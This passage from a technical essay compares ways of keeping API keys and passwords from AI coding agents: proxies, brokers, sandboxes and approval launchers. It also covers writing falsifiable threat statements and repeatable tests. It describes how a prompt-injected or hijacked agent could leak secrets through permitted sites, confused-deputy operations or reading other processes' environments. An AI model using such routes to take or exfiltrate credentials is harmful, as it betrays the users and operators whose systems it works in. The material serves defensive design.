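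A team can also put the proxy on another machine, so that a kernel flaw on the agent's machine doesn't expose the proxy's memory. Infisical's *Standalone agent proxy* describes a proxy that identifies each agent by a short-lived token and adds only the credentials that agent may use. Infisical's *AI agents* also says a separate machine is preferable for a related product, but notes that the product doesn't sandbox the agent. The agent's machine may still hold other credentials worth protecting.

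Opaque, a credential broker, carries out whole operations for the agent. For example, the agent can ask it to store a named password as a secret in a GitHub pipeline. Opaque fetches the password, encrypts it, sends it to GitHub and reports whether this worked. This approach suits tasks in which the agent never needs to see the credential.

Opaque sorts operations into three classes. "Safe" operations use a secret without returning it, "SensitiveOutput" operations may return something related to a credential, and "Reveal" operations return the secret itself. Agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol can use only "Safe" operations, but the label covers only what an operation returns. If an operation writes a password to a repository and the agent can choose any repository, it can choose one that an attacker controls, which makes Opaque a confused deputy. Opaque's rules can and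 should restrict the destination for this operation. The agent also needs a sandbox that blocks access to the keychain and the other stores Opaque reads.

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a design for pipelines, where programs in a job normally share one set of credentials. GitHub puts the agent in a container without secrets. A proxy in another container holds the key for the model provider, and a gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools. A firewall limits which sites the agent can contact. The agent can read the host's files, except in selected folders that GitHub covers with empty ones, so it can use compilers installed there.

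GitHub assumes that an agent can do harm even without a secret, for example by filling a project with pointless issues. While the agent runs, it can only propose changes. After it exits, other software checks whether the workflow permits each kind of change, whether the number of changes is within the limit (for example, three proposed code changes per run), and whether the text contains secrets or unwanted links. These checks don't depend on the agent's judgement, but they can't detect malicious code in a permitted change, so a person still has to review the code. The gateway needs extra protection because it has access to the host's Docker socket.

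### A test of one vault

There is little evidence on how well such designs work. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, in its own customer account, on 27 September 2026. In this product, code in a sandbox names a connector (a stored link to an outside service), and a component outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests for that service.

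The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, a source of economic data. They defined each probe's expected result in advance. The probes looked for credentials in environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the request as the program saw it. The probes also sent requests to three services that repeat whatever they receive, and to OpenAI, which neither connector covered.

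All 16 probes gave the expected result. Five tested whether the credential went only to the connector's own service, one tested whether an authorised request worked, and the other ten covered five other areas, two probes each. None of the three services repeated back a credential, and OpenAI rejected the requests as unauthenticated. GitHub accepted a request from code that held no token, which matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing.

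The FRED connector's request failed, without exposing anything, because it put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes and presented it as evidence that storing a credential centrally doesn't ensure that it is configured correctly.

The experiments show that this vault kept two credentials out of the places the researchers searched. They provide much less evidence about how it would hold up against an attacker, because the probes were fixed, no agent received hostile instructions, and the researchers didn't test redirects between sites or a compromised destination. Their search for known token formats could also have missed a token in an unusual format. The researchers acknowledge these limits and call a test with an established prompt-injection benchmark the most valuable next step.

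The researchers also scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25. They estimated that the vault reduces the risk from pasting a secret into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connector with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are opinions, but the difference makes sense because hiding a token from the agent doesn't change what the service will do when it receives the token.

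### What a proxy leaves open

An agent allowed to delete branches through a proxy can delete the wrong ones even if it never sees the token. Proxy rules that restrict methods and paths reduce this risk, and limiting the credential's permissions at the service reduces it further. Such rules are hard to write for some services. For example, GitHub's GraphQL API uses the same HTTP method and URL for reads and changes, so the proxy would have to interpret the request's contents to tell them apart.

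Data can also leak through a permitted site. If the agent is allowed to write to GitHub issues, a planted instruction can lead it to post private source code in a public issue. A list of permitted sites won't prevent this, because GitHub is on the list.

Responses can contain secrets too. If a service repeats back the credential it received, fnox replaces it with the placeholder. But a proxy can replace only the credentials it holds. A request that creates a new access token normally returns that token, and Terraform's state file may contain passwords that the proxy doesn't hold. The developer should block requests that return such secrets or send them to a broker that withholds the secret part of the response.

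Web proxies don't work for many programs. Fnox can replace credentials only in request headers and limits requests and responses to 10 MiB. Infisical's proxy can't carry SSH connections. terok's *Credential proxy* lists WebSocket connections, which stay open in both directions, and renewal of expired logins as unsupported. terok also leaves SSH keys as files in the agent's container, so the agent still has them.

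Of the developer's five credentials, the GitHub token and the model provider's key suit a proxy best, because programs send them in a header. The cloud key is harder to proxy because programs use the secret key to sign each request to Amazon's cloud instead of sending it, so the proxy has to calculate the signature itself. The two database passwords don't suit a web proxy, because PostgreSQL has its own protocol. The developer can instead provide a typed operation that runs approved queries outside the sandbox, or give the agent a test database with no sensitive data.

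### Choosing by the credential and the code

The choice depends on how much harm the credential could do and whose code or text could influence its use:

| What the credential can do | Reviewed code, and no text from strangers | Unreviewed code, or text from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, such as reading a test project | Scoped injection under the developer's account | A sandbox, with the credential given only to the command that needs it |
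| Limited harm that someone can undo, such as proposing changes to one project | Scoped injection with a short approval | A sandbox or container, with a proxy that permits only the necessary requests |
| Serious harm, such as changing production or publishing a package | A separate account or sandbox, with a broker and an approval for each use | No access to the credential, even through a proxy |

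Most coding sessions need a separate account, sandbox or credential proxy, because agents install packages and read web pages. A virtual machine is the better choice when the agent needs administrator rights or the code may be hostile, because an attacker has to get past both the virtual machine's kernel and the hypervisor.

An agent can prepare work that requires a powerful credential without having access to that credential. For a change to production infrastructure, it can edit the Terraform configuration in a virtual machine that has only a key for a test project. A person then reviews the configuration, and a separate pipeline that the agent can't modify creates the production plan. After someone approves that plan, the pipeline applies it with the production key.

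## What can a tool truthfully claim to protect against?

A developer choosing between a launcher, a sandbox and a credential proxy has to rely mostly on each tool's documentation. Nobody can check a claim such as "keeps your secrets safe from AI agents" without knowing which secrets it covers and what the agent can do. A threat statement is a claim precise enough that someone could prove it wrong.

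### The parts of a threat statement

| Part | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Asset | The thing the tool protects |
| Adversary | Who might take it, and what they can already do |
| Trusted components | Everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold |
| Guarantee | What the adversary can't do |
| Conditions | The settings and surroundings that the guarantee depends on |
| Exclusions | The adversaries and losses that the tool doesn't cover |
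| Test | A result that would show the guarantee to be false |

A tool's claim should state exactly what it protects and what it guarantees, because hiding a key is different from protecting what the key opens. In its rules for SHADI, the agent runtime described earlier, AGNTCY separates three actions a process may take: reading a secret, using it without reading it, and asking SHADI to deliver it to a child process. A credential proxy stops an agent from reading a key, but the agent can still use the key to delete something.

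A tool's protection can depend on trusted components that are easy to overlook. 1Password promises that credentials granted to one agent session are invisible to the others. That promise depends partly on the Claude application, because 1Password checks the application's code signature and then trusts it to name its sessions accurately.

LatchGate carries out registered actions for agents. Its *Security Model* promises that the effects of those actions will not occur outside LatchGate, but limits this promise to containers, pipeline jobs and locked-down virtual machines where LatchGate is the agent's only path to outside systems. On an ordinary laptop, an agent with another credential might take the same action directly.

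A threat statement can be short. oxtail coordinates one person's coding agents, and its *Security & privacy* explains that the tool keeps out other users of the machine but trusts every process running as that person. A developer worried about malicious packages can tell from this that oxtail won't help against them.

### What "raises the cost" has to specify

Many tools can't guarantee any protection against code running as the same user, so their developers say that the tools make an attack harder. This is informative only if the developers specify which step they have added, which adversary has to take it, and whether the adversary has to take it once or at every attempt.

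Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the cost of getting around a mechanism its "work factor" and advised designers to compare it with the attacker's resources. Their example is a password of four letters, which has

26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities.

This might be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords per second would need less than half a second.

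They warned that such calculations apply to few protection mechanisms. An attacker usually looks for a mistake in the software or waits for a hardware failure instead of trying every possibility, and nobody can reliably estimate how long the search or wait will take. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* adds that teams testing computer systems in the early 1970s kept finding such flaws, and that there was too little experience to estimate the work involved.

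Every process in the agent's sandbox can inherit the session token in nono's proxy, so a malicious test process can read the token from its own environment. Guessing the random 256-bit value would take about 10⁶³ years on average at a million guesses per second. That calculation is accurate, but it can mislead because it covers only attackers who have to guess the token.

Whether a cost recurs matters because attackers reuse software. If writing an attack takes W hours, each machine takes another c hours, and the attack reaches N machines, the average cost is:

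cost per machine = W/N + c.

Suppose it takes an attacker 16 hours to write code that waits for Terraform to start and reads its environment. If the code spreads to 1,000 machines with no further work, the attacker has spent about 58 seconds per machine. The next attacker may need even less time, because the `agent-framework` malware already contained code that reads other processes' environments.

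If a key expires after 15 minutes, a thief who wants continued access has to steal a new one each time. This may still be easy for malware that stays on the machine. The tool's claim should therefore describe the added step and let the reader judge how difficult it makes an attack, unless the developers have measured that.

### Published statements compared

Agent Secret's developer, kovyrin, describes it as "a local approval broker, not a sandbox". An approved command can use or leak the secret it receives, as kovyrin states in the project's README. kovyrin also lists threats that the tool doesn't protect against, including root (the administrator account on Unix-like systems), the kernel, a compromised macOS user session, a compromised password manager and a malicious approved child process. Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring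 that it can't release the data. Agent Secret doesn't provide this, and kovyrin doesn't suggest in the README that it does.

The README doesn't define a compromised user session, though. The term could mean an attacker in full control of the desktop, but it could also cover one malicious package in the test suite, which runs in the user's session and could look for the key. If the exclusion covers that package, the README should say so.

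The claims on Agent Secret's website are less careful. It promises, "Deny it and nothing leaks", but denying a request can't protect another copy of the key in a file. It also claims that the approved value goes only to the child process shown in the prompt, but Terraform normally passes its environment to its plugins. The website lists four limitations, but only one concerns an attacker. The others are missing features, such as Linux support.

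Apache Magpie describes the adversary through three failures that its setup should stop:

- An agent asked to set up a GitHub login reads a password file to save the user a step.
- A report from a stranger contains an instruction to paste cloud credentials, and the agent complies.
- A command inherits credentials that the developer's shell exported.

The exclusions are an attacker who knows that the project itself contains a secret, traffic disguised as a connection to a permitted site, and a malicious tool server that the user has installed for all projects.

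Apache Magpie calls its rules against commands such as `curl` "advisory" because an agent can start the same program in a form that the rules don't recognise. It relies on a list of permitted network destinations for actual enforcement, but that list doesn't cover commands run outside the sandbox or stop an agent from writing to a permitted site such as GitHub.

It is harder to defend Apache Magpie's claim that neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can ever read the file with the GitHub login. That may be true of the file, but `gh` runs outside the sandbox and can print the token. The block on that `gh` command appears to be one of the advisory rules, so the guarantee is weaker for the token than for the file.

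Agent Bondage's developer, nvk, calls the tool and its companions a "practical local hardening pattern, not a finished security product" and advises readers who want the strongest isolation to use a dedicated virtual machine. The page also lists what each part should and shouldn't do, which makes it easier to find the responsible part when something fails. The launcher, for example, checks programs but doesn't store secrets or restrict files. However, the page describes general worries, such as live keys and untrustworthy dependencies, without specifying what an attacker can do.

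OpenClaw's documentation is informal but clearer about the adversary. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, the documentation describes the containers as an imperfect boundary that limits access "when the model does something dumb". grith's *threat model* likewise counts a confused but non-malicious agent as an adversary, and does not cover a compromised user account.

The statement for kovra has nearly all the parts, including assets, guarantees, trust assumptions and exclusions. Its main weakness is that a guarantee overlaps with an exclusion. It claims to stop a hijacked agent from extracting secrets, but it excludes malware that reads another process's memory. A hijacked agent with a shell can write and run such malware. The claim is therefore sound only for an agent that can't run code of its choice, and the statement should include that limit.

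### Are injected secrets invisible to the rest of the machine?

On Linux, a secret passed to a child process as an environment variable is visible in `/proc`, and some other processes on the machine can read it. A February 2026 blog post claimed the opposite, that secrets injected into a child process are invisible to `/proc` and to everything else on the machine.

The launcher puts the key in the child's starting environment. Under the access rules in Linux man-pages, described earlier, root and normally other processes under the same account can read the key in `/proc/PID/environ`, whatever Yama's setting.

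The post's intended point may have been narrower and more accurate. Scoped injection can keep a key out of the harness's environment, shell history and project files, and other ordinary accounts normally can't read the child process's environment. A truthful claim would be: "The harness doesn't receive the key, and other ordinary accounts can't read it from the command's environment, but other programs running under your account usually can."

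Passing the key through a pipe would keep it out of the `environ` file, but the claim to protect it from "everything else on the machine" would still be false, because root can read the child process's memory. Kovyrin avoids this mistake by stating that hiding environment variables from the operating system's own interfaces is out of scope.

### Which controls work against which adversaries?

The table covers one asset, the value of the cloud key in the running example. It assumes that the harness starts without the key, that the rest of the developer's account has no readable copy, and that only an administrator can change the launcher, its rules or Terraform. Each cell describes what a control adds when the launcher's other controls are in place.

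The six adversaries differ in what they can do:

- A careless agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around controls.
- An injected agent with limited tools follows hostile instructions, but it can only read project files and request listed operations. It can't edit anything that a permitted program will run.
- A malicious unrelated child, such as a package in the test suite, collects only what it inherits.
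- Arbitrary same-user code searches everything the account can reach.
- A malicious approved child, such as a Terraform plugin, is supposed to receive the key.
- Root controls the whole machine.

| Adversary | Scoped injection | Binary pinning | Argument array with option rules | Approval gate | Sandbox with credential proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless agent | Prevents: its environment has no key to print | Prevents: another copy of Terraform that it installed gets no key | Prevents: a stray `&&` can't start a second program with the key | Adds work: a person also has to miss the mistake | Prevents: the sandbox has no key to print |
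| Injected agent with limited tools | Prevents: its tools can't read other processes | Prevents: it can't choose an unrecorded program | Prevents: the launcher refuses unlisted options | Adds work: a person has to agree | Prevents: it can make only permitted requests |
| Malicious unrelated child | Prevents: it inherits no key | No effect: it doesn't imitate Terraform | Prevents: it can't share a command line with Terraform | No effect: it doesn't request the key | Prevents: it inherits only a stand-in token |
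| Arbitrary same-user code | Adds work: it has to read the key during a run | No effect: it can read the real Terraform's environment | No effect: it doesn't have to send the launcher a command | Adds work: it has to wait for an approved run | Prevents, for code inside the sandbox: the key is outside |
| Malicious approved child | No effect: it receives the key | No effect: it matches the record | No effect: it can misuse the key with permitted arguments | No effect: a person has approved it | Prevents: it can send requests but can't copy the key |
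| Root | Adds work: it has to run or change the launcher first | No effect: it can change the record | No effect: it can change the rules | No effect: it can remove the prompt | No effect: it can read the proxy's memory |

A hijacked agent that can edit files and run commands can run arbitrary code as the same user, and none of the launcher's four controls prevents that code from taking the key. A developer who advertises protection against prompt injection therefore has to specify which tools the agent has.

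The approval gate doesn't prevent any of the six attacks, because a person decides the outcome. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call such a rule a "prescript", which discourages abuse by creating an opportunity for human judgement before access. Approval can promise only that, especially since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command.

Saltzer and Schroeder would object to describing a tool as security if it only protects against careless agents. Their definition of protection excludes features that only prevent mistakes, and they considered it wrong to claim that a system with only these features provides any security. Their distinction is still useful, but careless exposure is a large part of the problem with agents. A tool can truthfully claim to prevent accidents, as long as it doesn't imply that it also stops deliberate attacks.

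Scoped injection has "no effect" against a malicious approved child process only for the cloud key. It still keeps the developer's other four credentials out of a malicious plugin's environment.

### A weak statement and a defensible one

A weak statement for the launcher might read:

> Our launcher keeps your cloud key secure. Only approved programs can access it, and your agent never sees it.

The first sentence doesn't name an adversary. The second is false on an ordinary Linux system, where unapproved programs running under the same account can usually read the key. Even the promise about the agent fails if Terraform prints the key.

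This version can be defended if the launcher passes the tests described below:

| Part | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | "The launcher protects the value of your cloud key. It doesn't protect the cloud account from misuse by Terraform." | The launcher has no control over the requests Terraform makes |
| Guarantee | "It gives the key to the recorded copy of Terraform for an approved `terraform plan`, and to no other program that it starts." | Terraform starts its plugins itself and may pass the key on |
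| Adversary | "This keeps the key from a careless agent, from a hijacked agent that can only read project files and request listed operations, and from a program that collects only what it inherits." | The launcher's controls can prevent only these three attacks |
| Added work | "Other code under your account has to read the key while Terraform runs. An attacker can write the necessary software once and reuse it." | This specifies the step, the adversary and how often the adversary pays |
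| Conditions | "The harness must start without the key, and no other readable copy may exist in your account. Only an administrator may be able to change the launcher, its rules, Terraform or its plugins. Terraform must use a reviewed copy of the project's configuration that the agent can't edit." | Without these, an adversary can avoid the launcher or make Terraform run another program |
| Trusted components | "We rely on the operating system, the password manager, the cloud service, Terraform and its plugins." | A fault in any of them could release the key |
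| Exclusions | "We don't protect the key from code that searches your account, from a malicious Terraform or plugin, or from root. Terraform's output may contain the key." | The four controls don't prevent these losses |
| Test | "Each release has to pass the published tests. If one fails, this statement is false for that release." | Users can repeat the tests themselves |

Many developers won't meet all of these conditions. For example, a developer who installed Terraform with Homebrew on a Mac normally owns the program file. The launcher can check some conditions at start-up, such as who owns that file, and refuse to release the key if one fails. The launcher can't find every copy of a key in the account, so the statement has to leave the user to check for other copies.

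An exclusion is more useful when a tool's developers explain it. OpenAgentLock's threat model excludes malware already on the machine because, its developers write, "We hook the harness, not the OS." A user can infer from this that other programs outside the harness are excluded too.

Users also need to know how much damage an excluded attack could do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before a person or another system has to make a decision. With a read-only Terraform key, that might be copying every password in the state file. With a key that can change production, it might be deleting the company's databases. A company may therefore accept an exclusion in the first case that would be unacceptable to a company in the second.

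The model statement doesn't mention a log, although the launcher may keep one. Saltzer and Schroeder compare records of a compromise to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but leaves visible damage. They doubted that such records work well in computers, where a clever attacker can erase them. A process that reads the key from Terraform's environment never contacts the launcher, so the launcher's log would show only a normal approved run. A log of which commands received a key therefore can't rule out theft.

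### Tests that a maintainer can repeat

The tests need a dummy credential, a random string that no service accepts and that changes with each run. The maintainer stores it in a test vault and adds a small test program to the launcher's list of pinned programs. The test program reports its arguments and whether it received the dummy credential, then waits a few seconds. It needs no network access.

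| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Run the test program with approval | It receives the dummy |
| Run an ordinary command from the harness and search its environment | The dummy is absent |
| Put another harmless program with the same name earlier in `PATH` | That program doesn't receive the dummy |
| Replace the test program while the approval prompt is open | The launcher starts nothing, or starts only the original file |
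| Pass `notes; date` as one argument | The test program reports one argument, and `date` doesn't start |
| Request an option that isn't on the list | The launcher refuses before it fetches the dummy |
| Change the arguments, directory or credential reference after approval | The launcher refuses |
| Use an expired approval, then send two requests at once with a single-use approval | The expired one fails, and only one of the two requests succeeds |
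| Search the harness's transcript, the launcher's log and temporary files | The dummy is absent, including in Base64 |
| On Linux, read the test program's environment from another process under the same account | The dummy is visible |

The first test is necessary because a launcher that never delivers a credential would pass most of the other tests. The search of transcripts and logs applies only to programs that don't print the dummy credential, because the statement excludes anything Terraform prints.

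The last test checks an exclusion. If the dummy credential is no longer visible, the maintainer shouldn't immediately advertise stronger protection. The machine may have an unusual security policy, or the test program may have exited too early. Each supported operating system needs its own test run, because the rules for reading another process differ between systems.

OpenAI distinguishes an attempted action from a completed one, and the tests should too. For example, when the agent requests a forbidden option, the maintainer has to check whether the test program started and received the dummy credential. The agent's refusal to continue isn't evidence that the launcher works, because the launcher has to work even when the agent doesn't refuse. Apache Magpie's setup includes a similar check that runs forbidden commands one at a time, because its rules may examine only the first command in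 a chain.

Some failures depend on timing, so the maintainer should repeat the test that replaces the program many times. If it never fails in n independent runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 successful runs, that limit is 0.3%. This may sound reassuring, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times against a launcher that fails 0.3% of the time has a chance of success of

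1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The launcher therefore must be designed to close the gap, for example by executing the file it has already opened. The repeated test can then catch a later change that reopens the gap.

Passing every test doesn't prove the statement. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement", because proving it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every threat. Tests can still show that a specific promise is false, but no one can disprove the bare claim that a tool is "secure".

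OpenAI also recommends deciding in advance which changes call for a new review. For this launcher, these would include a new way of delivering credentials, support for another operating system and a changed default. If a test fails shortly before a release, the maintainer can either fix the launcher or remove the corresponding promise from both the statement and the website.
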